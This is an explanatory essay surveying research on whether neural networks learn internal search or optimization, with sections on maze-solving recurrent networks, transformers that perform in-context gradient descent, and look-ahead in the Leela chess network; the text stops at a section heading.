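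## Networks that solve mazes larger than those they were trained on

Some networks can solve mazes 500 times the area of any they trained on, and the best understood of them seem to do so without comparing any routes. Maze-solving networks are a natural place to look for a learned optimizer. An agent that found a detour in an unfamiliar game level would give some evidence of search, and solving a maze seems to require little besides search.

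### From 9×9 to 201×201

The network receives a picture of a maze with the start and goal marked, and must return a picture of the same size showing the route between them. During training it is shown the correct routes but not the steps for finding them. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) gave this task to recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Each application is an *iteration*. The experimenter can add iterations after training without changing any weights, whereas an ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers.

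The networks trained on 9×9 mazes. This size includes the walls, so each maze has only a 5×5 grid of cells. The networks then solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and over 70 percent with five extra iterations.

Many more iterations made the answers worse, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it:

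- *Recall* feeds the original maze into every iteration, so the network can't lose track of the problem.
- *Progressive loss* starts some of the training from a half-finished solution, reached after a random number of iterations, and asks for the answer after another random number. This discourages behavior that works only at, say, the fifth iteration.

After training on 9×9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97 percent of 59×59 mazes on average. Networks with recall alone solved 83 percent, and those without recall failed. Bansal and his co-authors then tested a network on 100 mazes of size 201×201, running 2,000 iterations on each, and it solved 74. In 20 of the 26 failures, only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong.

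*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) has since got better results with a much smaller network, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the 3×3 square around it. All the cells share one learned rule with about 10,000 weights, compared with 784,000 in the earlier network. Like the earlier network, it was trained only on 9×9 mazes, and it solved all the 201×201 test mazes in 13,000 iterations.

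### Two ways through a maze

The mazes in these tests have no loops, so exactly one route joins the start to the goal. In the small example on the left below, S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and the lowercase letters are open cells.

```
   maze            dead ends filled     steps from S

S  a  b  c  d       S  a  b  .  .       0  1  2  3  4
#  #  e  #  #       #  #  e  #  #       #  #  3  #  #
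h  g  f  i  #       .  .  f  i  #       6  5  4  5  #
#  #  #  j  #       #  #  #  j  #       #  #  #  6  #
#  #  #  G  #       #  #  #  G  #       #  #  #  7  #
```

*Dead-end filling* repeats one local rule, described in the blog post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*: discard every cell that has only one remaining neighbor, except the start and the goal. In the first round, d and h each have one neighbor, so the rule discards them. That leaves c and g with one neighbor each, so the second round discards them. In the third round, every remaining cell has two neighbors or is an endpoint, so the procedure has found the route S-a-b-e-f-i-j-G without comparing routes.

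*Breadth-first search* works outward from the start. It labels S with 0, the open neighbors of S with 1, their unlabeled neighbors with 2, and so on until it reaches G, which gets a 7. It then walks back from G, always moving to a cell with a lower number. At f, for instance, it can go to e (3) or g (5), and it goes to e.

The two methods give the same answer here, but they can differ when a maze has a loop. Suppose we remove the two walls below d, so that a passage runs from d down and around to i. There are now two routes, one of seven steps and one of nine. Dead-end filling removes g and h and then stops with both routes still marked, because every cell on the loop has at least two neighbors. Breadth-first search still finds the shorter route. When it traces back from i, it can step to f (4) or to the new cell on the right (6), and it chooses f because its number is lower.

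### What is known about the learned rule

The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes work done at FAR AI, a research organization, by someone who wanted examples of mesa-optimizers and hoped to find one in Bansal and colleagues' network. The author retrained that network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 one and plotted its output at each iteration. Dead ends turned dark first. The darkness spread back along the passages and waited at each junction until all but one of the branches had filled. If any of those branches had carried a bright signal from the start or goal, the junction turned bright, and otherwise it turned dark. The author recognized the procedure afterwards, from an encyclopedia article, as dead-end filling. (The work led on to a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.)

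Plots of this kind suggest a rule but can't establish it. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) gave the original network a harder test of whether it fills dead ends, using mazes with loops, which it had never seen. A network that fills dead ends should wrongly leave the loops in its answer, and this one did. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of a dead-end-filling program 98.8 percent of the time, including on mazes it got wrong. This is much better evidence of dead-end filling than success on larger mazes, which breadth-first search would also have solved.

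But the network does not always behave like dead-end filling. In every training maze, the start was a dead end. When Knutson and his co-authors allowed it to have several neighbors, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. The only pattern they found in the failures was that more neighbors made them more likely. Dead-end filling also stops when no dead ends remain, whereas the network's activations usually kept alternating between two states (in 98 of 100 mazes of size 59×59), even when its answer was correct and no longer changing.

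The learned rule also seems able to reopen cells, which plain dead-end filling never does. Partway through one maze, Bansal and colleagues replaced the network's activations with those from 50 iterations on a different maze. With recall, the network returned to the solution of the first maze. Plain dead-end filling could not have done so, because the other maze's activations would presumably have closed parts of the right route.

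That doesn't require comparing routes either. Suppose that each cell sends each neighbor a yes if the cell is the start or goal, or if any of its *other* neighbors has just sent it a yes. A cell belongs to the route if it is the start or goal, or if it receives a yes from two sides. In a maze without loops, the signals from the tips of the passages are correct after one step, and correct signals then spread inward, whatever the initial signals were. Whether the network uses anything like this rule is unknown, but the example shows that a fixed local rule can recover from tampering. Flint's definition of an optimizing system depends on that kind of recovery, so the maze network is a fair candidate, unlike the clock-addition network.

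Other maze networks may use other rules. *NeuralSolver* (2024), which presents a different recurrent design, reports that its network also appears to begin at the dead ends on 61×61 mazes. From watching the activations, Etcheverry and colleagues describe something closer to a mixture of the two methods, in which activity first spreads along all the passages at once and waves then run back to prune the dead ends.

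Networks that can handle loops are the least understood. When Knutson and colleagues retrained the recurrent network on 9×9 mazes that included even a few loops, its overall accuracy jumped, and they think it may have learned a different kind of algorithm. But the retrained networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match the networks' answers to any algorithm.

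### Why extra steps don't show search

Maze networks do best on the last of the four tests for search, because their answers clearly improve with more computation. But dead-end filling, which only repeats a fixed rule, also improves with more computation. On the small maze above, it leaves c and g wrongly marked after one round and corrects them in the second. Passing the fourth test is therefore a sign that a network iterates, but it can't show on its own that the network searches.

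Dead-end filling does poorly on the other three tests. It stores one image of the maze rather than several candidate routes, and no part of it scores a route. The FAR AI post nevertheless calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that this range of goals is too narrow for the network to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. However, the endpoints are part of the input. Moving them changes the problem, as replacing 55 + 71 with 60 + 70 does, but not the criterion for a good answer. Changing the objective would mean, for example, getting the network to favor routes that avoid the edge of the maze, which would have no effect in a maze with only one route.

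In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) give a better argument for calling the rule optimization. Their system learns an *energy*, a score for every way of opening and closing the cells of a maze, and then changes cells one at a time to lower it. With only 18 learned numbers, it solved every test maze in a set of 30×30 mazes with unique routes. They inspected the numbers and found that each move closes one dead end. So the same fixed rule can also be written as descent on an explicit objective.

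Suppose, for illustration, that each open cell adds 1.5 to a total and each pair of adjacent open cells subtracts 1. Closing a dead end removes one cell and one pair, so the total falls by 0.5. Closing a cell with two open neighbors removes one cell and two pairs, so the total rises by 0.5. The small maze starts with 12 open cells and 11 pairs, for a total of 7. Closing its dead ends lowers the total to 5, and the process stops there because no single change would lower it further.

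However, closing everything except S and G would lower the total to 3, so with these costs a thorough search for the lowest total would return a blank maze. The rule finds the route only because it looks one cell ahead and stops early. Other costs can make the route the true minimum. In both cases, the procedure only chooses between changing a cell and leaving it alone. This can be called optimization, but it is far from a system that considers different means to an end.

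Breadth-first search can also be written as a fixed rule applied repeatedly, even though it measures distances and uses them to choose between routes when there are several. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) implements it with a set of handwritten local weights. At each step, one channel of the grid floods outward from the source and stops at walls, while another counts the steps since the flood reached each cell.

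The networks' behavior looks most like search when a maze has several solutions. On one such 30×30 maze, Etcheverry and colleagues saw their network settle on a valid route, switch to a shorter one and end on the shortest. The network could be comparing whole routes, or it could be making local distance estimates that improve as information arrives from farther away. Telling these apart would require an intervention, such as finding where the network represents the distance from a junction, changing that representation and checking whether the route changes to match.

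### Adding longer numbers

Addition can also test whether a network handles longer inputs, but it doesn't involve finding a route. Long numbers are hard for a network because of carries. In binary, 0111 + 0001 = 1000, so the rightmost digit of an input can change the leftmost digit of the answer, and in longer numbers a carry can pass through more digits.

The same difficulty arises in a simpler task. Bansal and colleagues gave their recurrent networks strings of bits and trained them to compute, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Changing the first bit changes every answer, but each layer can pass information only one position along. With recall, an iteration contains five layers, and there are four more outside the loop, so after the 30 iterations used in training a bit can influence answers at most 30 × 5 + 4 = 154 positions away. That is enough for the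 32-bit training strings. The last answer for a 512-bit string depends on a bit 511 positions back, and information from that bit takes at least 102 iterations to arrive.

A feed-forward network built from such layers, with the depth of 30 iterations, therefore can't express a rule that solves 512-bit strings, whatever weights training finds. The recurrent network can, because it can run for longer. With both training changes, it solved over 97 percent of the 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. Networks without recall could run just as long but solved almost none, so being able to express the rule was not enough.

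Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU (2015) applies the same kind of repeated local computation to addition itself. *DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks to learn algorithms, credits it with learning to add and multiply and with generalizing to sequences of arbitrary length, though no finite set of tests could fully establish that it works at every length. As Bansal and colleagues point out, such designs do more computation on longer inputs. This suits addition, where a carry may have to cross every column.

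Transformers face a different obstacle, because their attention can reach any position in one step and distance matters less. They can also use a rule for carries that doesn't depend on length. The carry into a column of a binary sum is the digit that appears twice in the nearest column to its right with two equal digits, or 0 if there is no such column. In 1011 + 0110, the second column from the right holds two 1s and the two columns to its left hold unequal digits, so both receive a carry of 1, and the sum is 10001.

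To apply this rule, the network must pair up digits with the same place value and identify the nearest column. If it learned to do this from the positions it saw in training, it may be unable to do it at an unseen position, such as position 50. *Index hints*, labels that mark the matching digits of the two numbers, provide some of the missing information. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that standard transformers struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers without such hints. The paper studies transformers that repeat their layers and learn when to stop. It trains them on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers of up to 60, a small increase compared with that from 9×9 to 201×201 mazes.

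It also counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right, so accuracy should fall somewhat with length even for a network that has learned the rule. If each digit independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, a 20-digit answer is entirely right 82 percent of the time and a 60-digit answer 55 percent. A sudden drop just past the training length, unlike this gradual decline, suggests that the rule itself depended on length. The collapse that Barman, Naim and Asher found in ordinary addition looks like such a drop.

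## Transformers that fit a regression inside one forward pass

The maze networks improve an answer by repeating one step, and it is debatable whether that step is optimization. Some transformers seem to repeat a step of gradient descent within a single forward pass, which is more clearly optimization. The researchers who discovered this call such networks mesa-optimizers.

They wanted to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. A language model that reads a few French words with their English translations can often translate the next French word. Since the weights do not change, anything the model learns from the examples must be in its activations.

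Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied this with a problem whose best answer is known. Each input contains pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of 20 random numbers and *y* is a weighted sum of them. Every input uses new weights, which the network never receives. The input ends with a new *x*, and the network has to predict its *y*.

The standard method for such problems is *least squares*, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the given pairs. Twenty pairs are enough for it to find the exact rule. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, Garg and his co-authors' 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. The transformer can't have relied on remembered rules, because even the best of the 32 million sets of coefficients used in training would have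 left an error of about 0.2 on a new input.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared a 16-layer transformer with several textbook methods. Its predictions agreed closely with those of least squares, even when the input had too few pairs to determine the rule. Many rules then fit the pairs perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the rule with the smallest coefficients, which is the conventional least-squares solution.

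A transformer's predictions can match those of least squares without showing how the network computes them. A formula gives the least-squares coefficients directly, and gradient descent can also approach them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares can itself be viewed as an in-context learner, since it takes in examples and returns predictions. To find out whether a transformer optimizes, researchers had to examine the steps between its input and output.

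### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Let *W* be a list of coefficients, so that the prediction for an input *x* is *W* · *x* (multiply matching entries and add). Its loss on *N* pairs is

L(*W*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*W* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

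A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *W* by

Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σ (*W* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

If *W* starts at zero, every prediction is zero and each error is just −*y*ᵢ. The new coefficients are therefore (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the prediction for a new input *x* is

(η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*)

An attention layer can compute this. It compares the current position with each of the others by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, scales the information from each position by the result, and sums everything. If it compares *x* with each *x*ᵢ and scales the matching *y*ᵢ, the sum is the formula above, apart from the constant η/*N*, which the layer's weights can supply. Standard attention first applies softmax, which converts the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. The construction omits softmax, so it uses *linear attention*.

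For example, suppose the hidden rule is *y* = 2*a* + *b* and the input lists three pairs: (1, 0) with *y* = 2, (0, 1) with *y* = 1, and (1, 1) with *y* = 3. The new input is (2, 1), so the right answer is 5. Comparing it with the three examples gives 2, 1 and 3. With η = 1, the prediction is (2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/3 = 14/3, or 4.67. Further steps bring it closer:

| Steps | Coefficients | Loss on the three pairs | Prediction for (2, 1) |
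|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 2.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.67, 1.33 | 0.037 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 1.78, 1.22 | 0.016 | 4.78 |
| 3 | 1.85, 1.15 | 0.007 | 4.85 |

The construction shows that a layer can take such a step. To test whether training leads to it, von Oswald and his co-authors trained a single linear attention layer on inputs with ten pairs each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After correcting for a difference in scale, they found that the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and that the average of the two sets of weights performed equally well. On larger numbers than it had seen in training, the layer got worse in the same way as the gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss on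 this kind of task implements one gradient step.

### Weighted sum or optimization?

The one-step formula can also be read as a weighted sum of the known *y* values, with no optimization involved. An example gets more weight the better its *x* lines up with the new one. In the example above, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 1. The calculation doesn't involve trying out a rule, measuring its errors and correcting it, because when the starting point is zero, the errors are the *y* values with the sign reversed.

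Garg and his co-authors had used the same estimate, apart from its scale, as one of the simple baselines for their transformer, and the transformer did far better. They described the estimate as an average of the values *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, while the other paper treated it as a step of learned optimization.

A second step is harder to describe as an average, because it depends on the errors that remain after the first. In the example, the first step fits the third pair exactly, but its prediction is a third too low for the first pair and a third too high for the second. The second step uses those errors to adjust the coefficients. The circuit for clock addition has no such feedback.

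Since the number of layers is fixed, one could still expand several gradient steps into a single formula in the *x*'s and *y*'s. That formula soon has a huge number of terms, while the description "take the gradient step again" stays short. So the case for calling these networks optimizers depends on whether deeper ones repeat the step.

Von Oswald and his co-authors first tested this by applying their trained single layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to be applied only once. After they reduced its step size, the loss fell exactly as it does in gradient descent.

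They then trained transformers with several layers, which did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant of gradient descent called GD++ closely matched these transformers. Plain gradient descent reduces the error faster in some directions than in others. In the example, the first step gets the sum of the two coefficients exactly right, but each step closes only a third of the remaining error in their difference. GD++ reduces this unevenness by shrinking the inputs most in the directions where they vary most.

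The evidence is weaker for deeper transformers. To match a five-layer transformer, the researchers had to tune two settings of GD++ separately for every layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights, which had worked for a single layer, now increased the loss.

### Training on sequences instead of regression problems

These experiments trained networks on regression problems, so it is not very surprising that the networks learned a method for regression. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues say in a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), that such training forces in-context learning to appear. They instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do.

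In the simplest of the artificial sequences, each element was a list of numbers, computed by multiplying the previous list by a matrix and adding a little noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so a network could predict well only by estimating the matrix from the sequence so far, using each element and its successor as an example of what the matrix does. In harder versions, part of each list was hidden or the rule was not linear.

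The first layer of the trained transformers prepared these examples by copying information from each element to the position of the next. After this layer, a probe at each position could recover the previous element almost perfectly. The later layers appeared to fit a rule to these pairs of consecutive elements.

The clearest results again came from simplified networks with linear attention, which received the pairs ready-made. A single layer performed one gradient step almost exactly. For deeper networks, the researchers found a formula that described each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and reproduced the network's performance almost perfectly. But they had trouble interpreting it as gradient descent, so they turned to probes. Both the next element and an intermediate quantity computed by their proposed algorithm became easier to read from the activations with each layer.

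They also compared ordinary softmax transformers to that algorithm. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a 3-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as that of three steps of the algorithm, and a 7-layer transformer behaved like seven steps. The match is more convincing because the researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings for the best performance, not for resemblance to the transformers. It is good evidence that each layer improves on the result of the one before. However, two different methods can have the same average error, so the match doesn't prove this, and neither do the probes alone.

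### Do other algorithms fit as well?

Akyürek et al. found that the algorithm a network most resembled depended on its depth. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares. Those with two to four layers came closest to *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. Single-layer networks came closest to one step of gradient descent, but the fit was poor.

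Some of this is compatible with gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues' inputs put *x* and *y* at separate positions, so a network must first combine each pair. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on such inputs in 2022, it matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because the first layer was used for the pairing. That may be why Akyürek's single-layer networks fit so badly. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after a few steps also tends to keep the coefficients small, much as ridge regression does.

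Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on a 16-layer network's activations. The sum Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. Gradient descent and the direct formula both need that sum to compute the coefficients, so this order is consistent with either method.

Other candidates are the "higher-order optimization methods" that transformers learn, according to the title of a study by Fu, Chen and colleagues cited in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024). These methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient, and usually need fewer steps than gradient descent. GD++ and the algorithm in the 2023 paper also correct for curvature, so the disagreement is partly over which iterative method the networks use. All of these methods reduce squared error, and there is much better evidence that the networks reduce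 it than there is for any particular method.

### Do language models do this?

In 2022, von Oswald and his co-authors hypothesized that language models learn from context in a similar way, but they expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. In their 2023 paper, they again say that more work is needed outside the controlled setting.

The main rival explanation is the *induction head*, a mechanism that finds earlier places in the text resembling the current one and predicts what came next there. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that their transformers can't rely on such lookup. The error of lookup grows quickly as the lists of numbers get longer, while the error of least squares hardly changes. Lookup also depends on softmax, but with long enough lists, replacing a single softmax layer with a linear one did little harm unless it was the first layer.

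This argument is strong for random lists of numbers but weaker for text, where words and phrases often recur exactly and lookup can therefore work more often. Finding the pairing layer inside a language model would not settle the question, because an induction head begins with the same step.

The 2023 paper also proposes an indirect test. If transformers work by solving small least-squares problems, giving them a layer that solves such problems completely should help. The researchers built such a layer, called the *mesa-layer*. On the artificial sequences, a network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer did better than every other network they tried, including 7-layer transformers.

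*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to language, with models of up to a billion parameters. For each piece of text it reads, a mesa-layer computes one list of numbers as an input (the *key*) and another as a target (the *value*). It then finds the linear rule that best predicts the values from the keys in all the text so far, giving older text less weight where that helps. It finds this rule using conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method for solving equations, usually with 30 steps. With zero steps, the layer would be an ordinary linear attention layer.

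The largest MesaNet predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size, but better near the beginning of a text and worse further on. On tests of recalling details from the input, it scored 42 percent and the transformer scored 52. Running fewer solver steps made its predictions worse, especially late in a text, where the equations are harder to solve. When the solver could stop as soon as its answer was accurate enough, it needed about nine steps on average to do as well as with 30.

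MesaNet certainly optimizes during its forward pass, and this helps with language modeling, but programmers wrote the solver. Training determines which keys and values the layer has to relate, so von Oswald and his co-authors say that it discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". MesaNet resembles the Go programs that combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search. MesaNet's success makes it more plausible that an ordinary language model would benefit from solving such problems, but it is not evidence that any ordinary language model has learned to.

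### An objective the input can't change

A transformer that has learned gradient descent on squared error can multiply each error by the corresponding input to get the update, without computing the squared error itself. The objective affects only the form of the update, so a different objective would need a different update. To minimize absolute error, for instance, the network would have to use only the sign of each error.

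The choice of error measure can change the prediction a great deal. Suppose the input *x* = 1 appears three times, with *y* values of 1, 1 and 10. Minimizing squared error gives a prediction of 4, the mean, while minimizing absolute error gives 1, the median. Someone using the network can supply other pairs in the input, or repeat a pair to give it more influence, but can't change which error the network minimizes, because the weights determine that.

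The training task determines what counts as a good fit. Garg and his co-authors trained a separate transformer, with its own weights, on rules in which only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero. It did better than least squares and about as well as Lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and so favors rules with few nonzero ones. Of the four tests for search, regression transformers therefore do well on using more computation and badly on exchanging the objective.

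A fixed objective can also be wrong for a new input. In 2023, von Oswald and his co-authors gave regression problems to transformers that they had trained only on sequences. These networks treat every element and its successor as an example, so in the list *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, they fit the useful pair *x*₁ and *y*₁ but also the unrelated pair *y*₁ and *x*₂. They still learned from the examples, though less well than they could have, and their error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares fitted to the same overlapping pairs showed the same rise. Performance improved considerably after the researchers trained a special marker to insert after each real pair.

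This is a harmless version of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Fitting all neighboring elements was the right objective for the training sequences, but the network still fit them where that objective was no longer quite right.

### Two meanings of "mesa-optimization"

In the abstract of a workshop version of the 2023 paper, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues define mesa-optimization as a learned process in which the model constructs an internal learning objective and then finds a solution by optimization. A transformer that fits a linear rule to its input meets this definition.

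It also arguably satisfies the 2019 definition, since gradient descent does and a network that runs several steps of it should too. "Risks from Learned Optimization" names meta-learning, which trains systems to learn, as the existing research that "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers". But the paper sets aside cases where the task itself is optimization, and training a network only on regression problems comes close to that, so the networks trained to predict sequences are better examples.

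The two uses differ mainly in what the objective is about. Hubinger and his co-authors worried particularly about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". A regression transformer's objective is to choose coefficients that fit the numbers in its input. Its choice doesn't change those numbers, and fitting them as well as possible only produces the least-squares answer. An agent that searches for routes to red objects chooses among actions, and it can reach its objective only by changing something outside itself.

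The claim that "transformers are mesa-optimizers" may therefore be true in the regression sense without implying that any transformer plans or pursues a goal in the world. Conversely, even if language models learn from context entirely by lookup, they could still plan in another part of the network.

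## Look-ahead in a chess network

Playing chess is closer than regression to the kind of search Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because the merit of a move depends on what happens afterwards. In 2019 they thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like search. Networks now play well without hand-written search, and researchers have examined one of these networks in detail.

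Three claims about look-ahead are easy to confuse: that the network represents moves that come later in the game, that those representations influence the move it makes now, and that it compares several continuations by how well each turns out. A network that follows a single line of play to checkmate is looking ahead, but it is searching only if it also compares that line with others.

### Strong play without a tree search

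In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search"), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million human games. The labels came from Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through future positions. Stockfish spent up to 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

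The transformer receives a position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate. A short program plays by running the transformer on every legal move, around 30 in a typical position, and picking the one with the highest prediction. In fast games on the website Lichess, this player reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and his co-authors count as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a later paper on such networks, uses "master" instead, arguing that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence.

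The player also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions had appeared in training, so memorized answers can't explain the result.

The network does get a little help from search, though. The program around it tries every legal move, which is a search one move deep. The program also consults Stockfish when the top five moves all have a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent. Ruoss and his co-authors added this step because the training labels gave every forced checkmate the same 100 percent, whether it took three moves or five, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any.

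The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) needs only one forward pass per position. It has 243 million weights and assigns a probability to every possible move at once, and the program plays the most probable legal one. It was rated 2347, compared with 2299 for the earlier player on the same scale, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. *Chessformer* (2026) continues this work with a 191-million-weight network trained to imitate Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a network with a tree search.

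### Learning the results of a search

Leela's training shows how the results of a search can end up in a network's weights. The network outputs a *policy*, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a *value*, which estimates how the game will end. During a training game, the tree search uses the policy to focus on promising moves and the value to evaluate the positions it reaches. Moves that keep looking good get more visits, and the engine plays the most-visited move.

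The visit counts then become the policy's training target. In a hypothetical case, the policy gives a sacrifice a 5 percent probability, but the search finds that it wins and spends 500 of its 600 visits on it. The target for that move becomes 83 percent, and gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network rates the move higher from the position alone. Over many millions of positions, the network learns to approximate in one pass what took the search hundreds of evaluations. This is known as amortized planning.

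This kind of training rewards the right outputs, however the network computes them. Ruoss and his co-authors show that a transformer can approximate Stockfish's estimates. They conclude that it can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, which is a stronger claim, because a network can match an algorithm's answers using a different method. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock, for example, combines angles to get the same answers as ordinary addition.

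They did find that the number of layers matters, which is at least compatible with a calculation in several steps. Among small networks of equal size, puzzle accuracy was 55 percent with two layers, 41 percent with four and about 80 percent with eight, then stayed roughly level up to 32.

A network can also benefit from learning about later moves. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict both the next move and how the game would continue was 653 rating points stronger than one trained on the next move alone. Leela's policy target, by contrast, contains only the next move, so if its network represents later moves, it does so because this helps it choose the next one.

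### Finding a later move inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such representations in a 15-layer Leela network with 109 million weights. They used only its policy, without the tree search. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final activations on the squares the piece leaves and lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also represent later moves on the squares those moves involve.

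They wanted positions in which looking ahead would be hard to avoid, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and filtered them heavily. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second. A puzzle stayed in the set only if

- Leela gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at least 50 percent,
- a much weaker network gave none of those moves more than 10 percent, and
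- the weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, passed the filter. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Such sacrifices are common in the filtered set. In 83 percent of its puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 percent before filtering.

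For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as moving one piece, that spoiled the winning move. They chose changes that hardly affected the weaker network's output, to isolate what Leela computed and the weaker network did not. Then they patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

As expected, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. In between, the square where the third move lands became important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing the activations of the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce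 50 percent to 37 percent.

Information about the third move has to reach the first move's landing square to affect the choice. One attention head, L12H12 in layer 12, seems to carry it there. Jenner and his co-authors set to zero the single number that controls how much information this head passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention numbers together had a much smaller effect.

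The researchers also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, a bishop or a rook moves. These heads might help the network work out what a piece could do after a later move. To test this, they took puzzles with solutions longer than three moves. They blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left open the connection back to the square the piece came from, so the network could still consider the move itself. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

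They also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations and the first move's landing square. Using activations from after layer 12, the probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights. Together with the patching and ablation results, this is good evidence that Leela represents a later move in these puzzles and that the representation influences its choice of move.

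### What this leaves out

Jenner and his co-authors make no claim about ordinary positions, where a player may not need to calculate. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because otherwise they could not know which later moves to look for. The effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head.

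The researchers also can't say how Leela arrives at the third move. A tree search has to work out the opponent's reply before it can judge the move after it, yet patching the reply's landing square had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best defense wouldn't lower Leela's rating of its own move. A later probe found the reply in the activations, so the network does represent it in some form.

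Another possibility is that Leela recognizes some combinations as whole patterns. A player who has seen many sacrifices followed by a rook checkmate may notice that the rook's square matters without picturing the position after each move. Such a player would still use a representation of the later move. The tests with the piece heads suggest that Leela uses what the piece could do from its new square, which makes a simple version of this explanation less likely. They don't rule out that Leela has learned a large number of such patterns.

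### How far ahead, and in which positions

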